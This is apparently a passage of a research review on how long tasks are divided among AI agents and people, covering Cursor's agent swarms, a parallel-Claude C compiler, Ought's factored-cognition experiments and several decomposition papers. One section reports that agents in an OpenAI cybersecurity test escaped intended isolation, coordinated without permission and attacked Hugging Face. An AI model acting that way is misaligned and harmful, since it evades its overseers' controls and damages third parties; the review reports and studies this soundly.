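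The architecture score is the most relevant of these results. There were few merge conflicts because the planners had kept workers from editing the same code at the same time. But the planners had apparently not found parts that barely affect one another, which Simon's theory requires of a good division. A low number of merge conflicts is therefore weak evidence that a project has been divided well.

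It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed. Willison (2026) reported in late January that one engineer with one agent had built a solid basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws pages, in three days and 20,000 lines of code. That project is smaller than Cursor's, but it suggests that having a capable person make the decisions can greatly reduce the amount of code needed.

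In July, Cursor compared its old system with a new one on a different task, building the widely used database program SQLite from scratch (Lin, 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The systems had only SQLite's 835-page manual to work from, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Every version of the new system passed all the tests, while the old one got bogged down in merge conflicts.

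Both systems had planners, so this comparison can't show whether planners are necessary, but it suggests that planners need shared traces too. Cursor had found that two planners would sometimes unknowingly build the same thing in different places and in different ways. It responded by having agents record design decisions in shared documents, with links from the code that depended on them. The agents also kept a short guide to surprising discoveries, which every new agent received at the start. Cursor still kept central direction. The product Lindh announced in September in *Introducing Projects* directs thousands of agents through one coordinator.

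### A compiler without an orchestrator

Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini got much further without a planner. His February 2026 report, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks, using nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites, and could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor. Even if all 16 agents ran without a break, the average session lasted less than three hours.

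No agent assigned tasks to the others. They coordinated through shared files, which is a fairly pure form of stigmergy. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second choose again. The agent did the work, merged it with what others had done, and deleted its file. A new session then began, with only the code and notes to carry over what the previous one had learned. Agents usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious next, which was often a failing test.

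Any of several differences could explain why claiming tasks worked here when it had failed at Cursor. Carlini's agents locked one task at a time, so they did not have to queue for a single file. There were also fewer of them, they used a newer model, and they had a large supply of separate failing tests.

The supply of separate problems ran out when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen agents were no better than one. They did not find a way out of this themselves. Carlini did, with the help of GCC, an established compiler that he knew to be reliable:

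1. A test program chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC. The new compiler handled only the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the new compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the program gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search.

Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately, and finding these pairs took a further technique. Carlini did the planner's job here by splitting a task with no obvious divisions into many separate ones.

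He had also done some of it earlier. He specified parts of the design, including an intermediate form of the code that would allow several rounds of optimisation. He gave some agents special roles, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the overall structure. Most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Compilers are also a very familiar kind of program, so although the agents had no internet access, the model had presumably learned from its training how people usually divide one up.

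Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the project seemed to have reached a limit. New features and fixes frequently broke working features, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults with little success. One step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs requires code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took over 60, so the compiler relies on GCC for that step. Carlini attributes the limit to the model's abilities. He did not run the project with a central planner, so it is unknown whether one would have raised the limit.

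### Leaders on a message board

Agents may also choose their own leaders. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and worked together without permission, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had assigned them a planner. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

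A leader emerged within a day. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task but a much larger budget, and so could keep working for longer. The newcomer concluded that it should delegate work and not try to own everything. It thought that too many agents were duplicating one another's efforts, and it sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Among 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that came from this leader, directly or through others. (With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.)

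But the leader was far from a central planner. Even while it was active, it sent only about 10% of the assignments on the board. When most agents turned to Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned agents to separate "lanes" of the work. The leader also sent some of these assignments but was not one of the main coordinators.

How long an agent could run seems to have greatly affected its role. The leader had a large budget and often used another long-running agent to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to run single experiments. The agents that could follow the work for days therefore tended to direct the ones that couldn't.

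Agents also developed rules for sharing work, such as naming an owner for a shared file or asking others to hold off. Once, a file disappeared and its owner then stopped responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file, so it announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also overwrote one another's work and complained about it.

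Some conventions spread by imitation. Two agents separately created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for them. Nobody used the first one. The second agent asked others to use its mailbox because the main board had become too crowded, and within hours another agent noticed a mailbox of this kind and copied it.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. They also warn that they relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and that these models made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. One researcher says the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some settings, so their organisation may not have been entirely spontaneous.

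Even so, several planners emerged within this group, each directing only part of the work. None emerged among Cursor's equal agents, which left the hard problems untouched. The two groups differed in their models, size and means of communication, and any of these differences might explain why leaders emerged in only one.

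## How well people decompose hard problems: the factored cognition experiments

Between 2018 and 2020, several years before these projects with AI agents, the research organisation Ought studied factored cognition in a similar way with people. It gave participants pieces of a problem, or turns working on one, that were too short for anyone to solve the whole problem.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* quantifies a thought experiment much like HCH. Suppose someone has 15 minutes and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of himself, each of whom also has 15 minutes and can hand out another 100. Together they make a group of up to 10,101 members with about 2,500 hours of labour, which is more than a working year.

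### A programming relay

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which each programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed it to someone who had not seen it. The idea began as a proposal for a game played by email. Its inventor thought turns of ten seconds would be hopeless and turns of two weeks much easier, and wondered how much ten-minute turns would slow people down.

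The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. Ought expected one of its players working alone to solve each problem in 20 to 90 minutes. The first player received only the problem and wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player continued from both. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

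One puzzle of this kind asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers no larger than k. Each such sum either contains no k or contains at least one, so

p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k)

and the answer is p(100, 99). A player who finds this rule can leave it for the next player, who can program it in ten minutes without knowing what it is for. That is an excellent cut, but finding the rule is most of the work, and somebody has to find it within a single turn.

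In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people, and spent 48 hours on them. They solved four. (The slightly earlier count in Ought's update of December 2018 is 98 players, 281 turns and about 47 hours.)

The 40 problems received 48 hours of work in total, an average of 72 minutes each, and one person working alone might have needed that long. The 15 problems with short chains received at most 50 minutes each. Many of the relays therefore stopped before anyone could tell whether short turns were the obstacle, which makes four out of 40 a less clear failure than it sounds.

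The longest chain is more informative. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a puzzle about "pandigital step numbers", which contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. One person should have needed less than a quarter of that time. The players made a lot of progress, but the program was supposed to track which digits a number had used so far, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The error was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes was hardly enough for a player to understand what a program of that size should do, let alone find the error.

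Other chains went better. Players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three attempts, each building quickly on the last. Seven people made good progress on Empty Chairs without finishing it. Ought counted A Scoop of Blancmange as unsolved because the players' answer, after 13 attempts, was still off by about 0.00000001.

### Notes that nobody has time to read

One participant sometimes understood a problem quickly and could follow the solution so far. At other times he opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases reading it took his whole turn. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained next step. One puzzle about prime numbers, for example, required a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug, however,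 often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

The relay formula T / (T − c) from the discussion of decomposed time horizons assumes that the catch-up time, c, is constant. In Ought's relay, c grew as the notes grew. Suppose each player has ten minutes and leaves notes that take half a minute to read. The second player then has nine and a half minutes for new work, the third has nine, and the twenty-first has none. The chain can do only 105 minutes of new work, however many players join.

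Shortening the notes can raise that limit, and some players did this without being told to. In the chain for one puzzle, several players spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Others crossed out old material or labelled it in square brackets so that later players could skip it. Ought also found it useful for players to write tests for parts of the problem and keep a list of tasks showing which were ready to start. But players usually needed several attempts to learn to improve the next player's position instead of getting as far as they could themselves.

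These are mostly the planner's jobs, but Ought appointed no planner, so each player had to work out in ten minutes what the others had done, what should come next, and how to describe it. This makes the relay a direct test of planning in short episodes. Ben Goldhaber, who ran it, came to think that people who divide a problem should first decide what each part will return to whoever asked for it.

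The relay is also the closest thing to the kind of measurement Greenblatt proposed, with ten-minute shifts instead of week-long ones. But his definition allows about 100 times the usual labour, which for puzzles that take 20 to 90 minutes would mean 200 to 900 players per puzzle. The longest chain had 41, so the results can't show that a ten-minute relay would have failed by his standard.

Another weakness was that Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The players also differed greatly in skill, and some could not have solved these puzzles with any amount of time. Most were strangers to each other and couldn't be confident that the code they received was correct. The summary in the official account describes the relay as less efficient than one person working alone, but the discussion concludes only that this is probably true of inexperienced players on Project Euler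 problems. The more cautious version seems right. Goldhaber himself thought the experiment had revealed little about factored cognition, because he couldn't tell whether to blame the puzzles, the teams or the software.

### Questions divided into trees

Ought's other program, Mosaic, required participants to divide the work into a tree of questions, whereas the relay let players divide it however they liked. Each Mosaic participant saw one workspace with one question, and could answer it or write subquestions. Each subquestion got its own workspace, where someone else could work on it without seeing the rest of the tree. Mosaic is much closer to HCH than the relay is.

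In July 2018, Ought was planning experiments with about five participants (Ought 2018). By December it had held seven one-hour sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's head, described its early experiments as small and said the participants knew the research background. In six of the seven sessions, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace in every session but the last.

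A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when divided this way, so division multiplied the labour by at least 6 and perhaps by 24. The factor is higher if those hours are elapsed time, since several people worked at once. Planning an hour's work at a time might add only 11% to the labour of a large project, but with 90-second pieces most of the effort seems to go into explaining the question and passing answers around. Participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted, mainly because the sessions were too short.

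Ought had expected a human manager to decide which workspace each participant in its sessions should see next. This was harder than expected, so Ought wrote a program to do it. The program kept two people from working on the same question, spread the effort evenly, and made sure that people answered subquestions before the questions that depended on them. So a simple program could do one of the planner's jobs, though only after the participants had chosen how to divide the questions.

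Participants also had to divide up time. Each workspace came with a time budget, and its user could pass part of it on to each subquestion. The group never settled whether people should use all the time they received or return what they couldn't use well. The 90-second limit made participants frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting the amount of text that went in and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters, because this still forces people to divide the question but gives them time to think about how to do it.

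In December, Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But they had already needed several rounds of practice on this one kind of question to get that far, and Ought suspected that it had not yet reached the really hard part. If practice helps this much, a group's first attempts are a poor guide to what it could eventually do, though they may better indicate how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

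A more theoretical result from the same period bears on Yudkowsky's challenge about agents who have one day each. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a question-answering system that remembers how people have answered and reuses their steps. He answered questions about two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. The system could then evaluate every other expression in the language without further help. This proves that a tree of tiny steps can in principle carry out any computation. However, Elkins already knew how to evaluate such expressions and how to divide the job into steps, so the result doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that somebody has to know this.

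### Checking an argument one step at a time

In 2019, Ought switched from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of experts' work (*What we do and why*, 2019). Experts could now take as long as they liked to produce an answer and an argument for it, and people who saw only small pieces of the argument had to judge whether it was sound.

Ought published the main results in January 2020. The experts in this case were its own staff, and the subject was film reviews by Roger Ebert:

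1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false.
2. The expert built a tree to support the claim, true or false. A tree of depth 1 contained only quotations from the review. A tree of depth 2 divided the claim into subclaims and gave quotations for each of these.
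3. Another expert added quotations that counted against the claim, the subclaims or the way the first expert had used the evidence.
4. At least four judges estimated how likely each step was to hold. They saw only that step and had not read the review.
5. The tree passed only if every step passed.

At depth 0, judges saw the claim with no evidence at all, which gives a baseline.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
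|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Ought's main analysis covers 49 trees, although the published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. The evidence clearly helped the judges, who were guessing without it. It is much less clear that dividing the argument further helped. Judges classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, a difference that could easily be chance. Some judges at depth 2 also saw slightly more text than those at depth 1.

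The accuracies are probably too high, because Ought chose its rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Under three different rules for depth-2 trees, accuracy was 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. The method did best, at 0.69, under a very strict rule that rejected a tree if almost any of its judgements (around 32 on average) gave a step a probability below about 23%. This rule rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones.

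A rule that every step must pass can reject many true claims, even with decent judges. If a sound step has a 15% chance of failing, a tree of four sound steps passes only 52% of the time.

The most relevant result for planning concerns the people who built the trees. They had read the entire review, so they had the whole problem in view when they divided it. To study the mistakes, Ought used a different rule from the one in the table, under which 12 true claims failed. Errors by the tree-builders contributed substantially to 8 of those 12. Some had written ambiguous claims, some had chosen subclaims that were too specific, and others had picked quotations that didn't clearly support their point. Seeing the whole of something is evidently not enough to divide it well. (This was foresight about a short text, however, and Ought's staff did not have to predict anything that would happen months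 later.)

Other failures had more to do with the material. In one review, short quotations called some activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the false claim that they were in high school. The review made clear in several places that they were older, but no 200-character quotation could show this. In another, one paragraph gave a good impression of the film, though no single sentence in it said much about its quality. An experienced tree-builder might do better with larger trees, as Ought hoped, but the evidence in these cases is spread across the text, and dividing it always loses some of the meaning.

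Judges also failed to notice when support for a conclusion was missing. One reviewer was glad that a film's artistic view of history had spread around the world, but several true-sounding subclaims in one tree led to the conclusion that he was glad its political statement had spread. Every subclaim was about the right subject, but none supported that conclusion, and the judges missed the gap. The opposing expert could not point it out because a rebuttal had to be a quotation from the review.

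Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. It therefore never ran the experiments with deeper trees and longer texts that would have shown whether the approach improves with scale.

### What the relay proves about factored cognition

The critic who gave the example of the business owner and the lawyer also argues that anyone with experience of companies should have expected the relay to fail. His account is second-hand, from a participant who told him that players spent their turns catching up, repeated one another's work and made little cumulative progress. The participant said that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

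He thinks this basically matches the official account, and the two agree about the time spent catching up. But he remembers turns of five minutes (he isn't sure of the figure), and they lasted ten. The official account describes several chains in which players built on earlier work, including one that ended in a solution. It doesn't mention a lone solver, and since only four problems were solved, "usually the same person" can't be based on many cases. He also recalls hearing in the summer of 2019 that the experiment was still to come, but the relay had ended the previous November.

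It is still plausible that a lone solver was behind some of the four successes, given how much the players differed in skill. If so, dividing the task did not contribute to those successes, because one person did the whole task within one turn.

Another alignment researcher, who is more hopeful about factored cognition, had predicted much of this before anyone played. For a puzzle about cube numbers that might take one person five hours, he expected a relay to need more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 players. His intuition was that no relay would ever solve it unless one player happened to be an expert who could do it in under ten minutes. A 45-minute puzzle seemed much more feasible to him, though he thought the fifth player might see the answer and ignore the work of the first four.

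The relay's poor results therefore do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose the critic had given the relay a 95% chance of doing badly and the hopeful researcher 85%. When it did badly, someone undecided between their views should have shifted the odds towards the critic by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.1. The hopeful researcher also recalls, though not with certainty, that Ought deliberately tested the hardest cases to find where factored cognition was shakiest. Failure on such cases is fairly weak evidence against the whole idea.

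Longer turns would test the disagreement better. Looking back, the hopeful researcher said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder problems. One possible reason is that, by the relay formula, if catching up takes eight minutes, ten-minute turns require five times the usual labour, but 30-minute turns require only about 1.4 times. He also suspected that the players would have done much better if they had agreed in advance on how to take notes and divide the work. The critic accepted that copies of an AI model could all use one carefully designed procedure, and thought trying such procedures on people should be a high priority. Ought began running relays with fixed teams by the end of 2018, but later dropped the project.

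### What carries over to AI copies

Some of the relay's problems should nearly disappear if the players are copies of one AI model. A copy can read ten pages in seconds. In the example where each player's notes take half a minute to read, the chain could do only 105 minutes of new work, but if a copy reads them in one second, the limit rises to about 50 hours, even if no one tidies the notes. Copies also have the same skills and can all be instructed from the start to leave a clear next step, which Ought's players had to learn by trial and error. A current model would probably solve most of these puzzles in one session, so a fair repeat of the experiment would need much harder problems.

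If a player leaves out the reason for a decision, or a tree-builder picks a quotation that drops the context, the next reader can't recover the missing information by reading faster. Fast reading also doesn't give a copy the rule that makes the puzzle about 100 easy to divide, unless the copy already learned that rule in training.

Having the same training may even make bugs harder to find. Suppose that each of 41 players has a 5% chance of spotting the faulty line in the step-number program. If their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will spot it. If they all notice exactly the same things, the chance stays at 5%. Copies of a model presumably fall between these extremes, since their answers vary somewhat between runs. The same is true of judging arguments. Ought's best results came from a rule that relied on one dissenter, although Ought saw the wide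 disagreement among its judges as a weakness. Copies would probably disagree less, which would make their verdicts more consistent but leave fewer chances for one of them to notice a missing step.

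## How language models fare when the division of work is supplied and when they choose it

Ought's relay players had to decide for themselves how to divide the task. In experiments with language models, the researchers have often divided the task themselves, or at least shown the model how to divide it. When a model finishes a long task that somebody else has divided, its success is good evidence about how well it carries out the pieces but hardly any evidence about how well it plans.

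### Recipes that people wrote

In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested capability amplification, the scheme that Yudkowsky had criticised, on five toy problems. One was finding the shortest route through a network. If every link has the same length, you can get the distance from A to B by asking how far each neighbour of A is from B, taking the smallest answer and adding one. The scheme calls for a person to break up the questions, but in the experiments a hand-written program did it. A neural network learned to solve the problems without seeing correct answers to the hard questions, and was at worst modestly slower than one trained on the answers. The network never had to find a rule like the one about neighbours, which is the hard part for a planner.

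In 2021, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into passages, the model summarised each passage, and then it summarised groups of summaries until only one was left. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, roughly the average for summaries by humans. Many of the others read like lists of events. The program can cut up any book in the same way, so nobody has to understand the book first. But the model summarises page 30 without access to page 400, so it has no basis for keeping a detail that only becomes important there.

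EleutherAI, an open research group, showed GPT-3 worked examples of nested arithmetic such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, solved by doing the innermost operation first each time. Its accuracy rose from 15% to 66% on the easiest problems and from 2% to 17% on the hardest. Worked examples made almost no difference on MathQA, a set of word problems with five answer choices each. GPT-3 scored about 22% with them and 21% without, and random guessing would have scored 20%.

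No single procedure solves all the MathQA problems, so GPT-3 would have had to work out a different way to divide each one. It may have failed because it divided them badly, but the individual steps were also harder, since many required knowing a formula such as distance = speed × time, and the examples contained errors. The result is therefore only weak evidence that choosing how to divide a problem is difficult.

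### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied a supplied division of work to a much longer task. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks and almost never with many more.

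MAKER makes every move a separate subtask:

1. A program gives a fresh copy of the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk.
2. The copy replies with one move and the position that results.
3. The program discards the reply if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies usually come from a copy that has become confused.
4. The program keeps asking other copies until one reply is three votes ahead of every other.
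5. The position in the winning reply goes to the copy that makes the next move.

The vote makes up for the executors' slips. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong votes agree with one another. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of a perfect game is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. If one vote in a thousand is wrong, which is roughly the rate for short replies in the experiment, a single vote per move has practically no chance of producing a perfect game. A lead of two votes gives about 35% and a lead of three gives 99.9%. A game a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four.

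The system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers. The formula assumes that different copies make independent mistakes, and their mistakes were nearly independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. A few moves in the full game were much harder for no obvious reason, and one took 18 votes to settle.

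Voting also needs small subtasks. With a 1% error rate per move, Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that assigning each copy 100 moves would nearly triple the cost of the game, and assigning 1,000 would multiply it by more than 20,000. A copy rarely gets 1,000 moves right in a row, so matching correct replies become very rare.

The researchers supplied the strategy and put it in every prompt. If the previous move left the smallest disk in place, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Following this rule doesn't require knowing why a move is useful or what comes after it. For this reason, Meyerson and colleagues separate execution from insight and claim success only at execution. They add that models suggest this strategy more often than any other when they aren't given one. A model could therefore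 probably have supplied it, though the Towers of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science.

The strategy also works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, copies that followed it perfectly would make 2,097,151 legal moves and build the tower on the middle peg, which is the wrong one. Nothing would look wrong until the end. Voting would not help, because every copy would have the same wrong instruction.

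### Carrying out a perfect plan

A model can also fail at a long task even with a perfect plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The model was therefore given all the knowledge and the whole plan it needed, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

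Under the constant-failure-rate model, a language model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task. A gain in accuracy that would barely show on a test of single steps therefore lets it finish tasks ten times as long equally often. Losing half of all runs within 15 turns corresponds to about 95% accuracy per step.

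However, the accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found part of the reason by editing the record of earlier turns. When they put more wrong totals into the record, the model made more new mistakes. Very large models did too, even though they stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the record was correct. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not make more mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

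When models had to add up many numbers in a single reply, they could complete far more steps with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, could not complete four steps, while R1, the version that reasons, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A model that fails at a long task may have had the right plan and made a mistake carrying it out, so these experiments weaken the common inference that such a model can't plan. They also explain part of MAKER's success, since a copy that starts fresh isn't shown earlier mistakes. But adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for executing long tasks in practice.

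### Lists that almost divide themselves

In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B divided the work itself. The model decided whether a problem was small enough to solve directly. If it was not, the model split it, solved the parts in the same way, and combined the answers. A part could refer to another part's answer, in which case it was solved after that part.

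The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model had to pick out a given letter from every word in a list and write the letters in order. In the other, it had to replace each word with its length and reverse the list. To use about as much computation as the method that divided the problem, the baselines solved the whole problem step by step many times and chose the most consistent answer.

Division made things worse or no better on short lists and helped on long ones. For picking out letters, it began to pay somewhere between 10 and 20 words when the prompt contained only examples of other tasks. With examples of the same task, the point came between 20 and 50 words, though the baseline was different. For reversing lengths it was between 5 and 7. The letters task shows where the errors came from when the examples were of other tasks:

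| Words in the list | Cuts correct | Small problems correct | Joins correct | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

Llama 3 never divided a task wrongly here, but it still failed 89% of the longest tasks because it made mistakes in solving the small problems and combining their answers. It had little choice in how to divide the work, however. The prompt gave it two options, doing the same thing to parts of the data or doing different things to the same data, and the one obvious way to divide a long list of words is into shorter lists.

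The same researchers proved a simple limit on what division can do. Let d be the chance of a correct cut, m the chance of a correct join, and u the chance of solving the whole problem directly. If every part has to be right, the chance of success is d × m times the chance that all the parts are solved, so it is at most d × m. Division can therefore help only if

d × m > u

A model that solves a problem directly 60% of the time, cuts it correctly 90% of the time and joins the parts correctly 65% of the time gains nothing from division, even with flawless executors, because 0.90 × 0.65 is 0.585. This makes precise the objection that the planner's job may be as hard as the task. Answering the objection only requires cutting and joining together to be easier than solving the whole problem at once.

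The limit assumes that mistakes never get repaired, but sometimes they do. In one attempt at reversing lengths, the model told a worker to replace each word with its length but left out the words. The worker asked for the list. At the joining stage, the model recognized that something had gone wrong and solved the original problem itself. This was easy with a list of five names, but a planner that leaves something out when dividing up a month's work usually can't do all that work itself.

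Meyerson and colleagues also let a model choose how to divide the work, in a small trial on multiplication. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, plus a rule for combining the answers, and other copies voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. A multiplication problem can be split in many ways (48,213 × 70,456 can become 48,213 × 70,000 + 48,213 × 456, for example), but that does not make the choice hard if most of them work. Every valid split leads to the same product, and schools teach several of them.

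### Everyday tasks with a model as planner

Office work leaves a model more choice in how to divide a task. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests a harness of the same name on 104 tasks from work, study and daily life, such as writing a report from web research or editing a set of slides. The model GLM-5.2 divides each request into at most six subtasks and does them in order, passing only the results and files from one to the next. It then compares the finished product with the original request and adds what is missing.

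They ran the same model on the same tasks with the division and the final check switched on or off:

| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Minutes per task | Tool uses per task | Tasks that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 9 |
| Division only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 5 |

The model's own cuts raised the score by about 3 points. The final check raised it by the same amount and took about two extra minutes instead of ten. Once the check was in place, adding division gained less than 2 points and made the tasks take 80% longer. On 17 of the 104 tasks, the version with only the check beat the full one. (With so few tasks and a language model as the judge, differences of this size may partly be chance.)

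These results show that a model can divide ordinary requests without doing worse on average. They show little about how well it divided them, because it already scored 0.771 without any division. That left a planner little room to improve, and an executor that could have done the whole task can work around a clumsy division. In one task, the model split an edit of some slides about flowers into research and editing. The editing subtask failed because of a file error, and the final check found the slides missing. The repair stage then used the research to produce them.

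### Training a model to divide work

If models divide tasks badly because they lack practice, developers can train them to do it better. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this for Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. The model acts as an orchestrator that can start up to about 100 subagents, give each a subtask and collect the answers. This training changes only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed. If both were changing, a better result might come from a better division of the task or from better subagents, and it would be unclear which to reward.

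At first such an orchestrator tends to do everything itself, since it can already work that way. Moonshot therefore gave it extra reward early in training for starting subagents. That reward alone would encourage it to start pointless ones, so Moonshot also rewarded completed subtasks. It phased out both rewards during training, until only the quality of the final result counted.

Moonshot reported that the trained orchestrator scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 60.6% for the model working alone. On WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts, the orchestrator scored 79.0, compared with 72.7 for the model alone. It was also up to 4.5 times faster. But a single agent that managed its context window better scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so most of the improvement on that test did not require dividing the work.

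Still, this is the most direct evidence that models can learn from results alone how to divide work, though it comes from tasks that make this unusually easy to learn. A table of 200 companies can be split by company, and no row depends on another. The training process can also score the answer as soon as the search ends, whereas a browser project offers no such quick reward.

### The same executor with different cuts

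An experiment could measure how much the division matters by giving one executor the same tasks with an expert's division, with the model's own and with none. None of these experiments tested all three conditions. The GPT-3 arithmetic experiment compared a human recipe with no recipe and found a gap of about 50 points on the easiest problems. OneDayAgent compared the model's own division with none and found a gap of 2 to 3 points. The difference between these gaps doesn't show how much better a human's division is than a model's, because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

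The two versions of the letters task come closest to comparing human and model choices of how to divide the work. Llama 3 divided the task correctly at least 94% of the time when the prompt showed how to divide it, and every time when the prompt showed only other tasks, so the human guidance did not improve the divisions. On the longest lists, the whole-task score was 45% with the guidance and 11% without it, but the prompts for solving the small problems and joining the answers also differed, and the errors occurred in those steps.

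Changing the model doesn't answer the question either. The OneDayAgent harness scored between 0.613 and 0.821 with five different models, but each model both planned and executed the work, so a low score could come from either role. Separating the two would require changing the planner and the executor one at a time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. It also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. But a better harness need not divide the work any better, so this finding doesn't show how much dividing the work well helps.

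### Why the tests make planning look easy

The tasks are short compared with the projects the dispute is about. OneDayAgent's tasks took less than an hour on average, and the hardest took about two hours. A model can keep most of such a task in its context window, and dividing it badly wastes only minutes. The tasks also end too soon for the dependencies that emerge only late in a project to appear.

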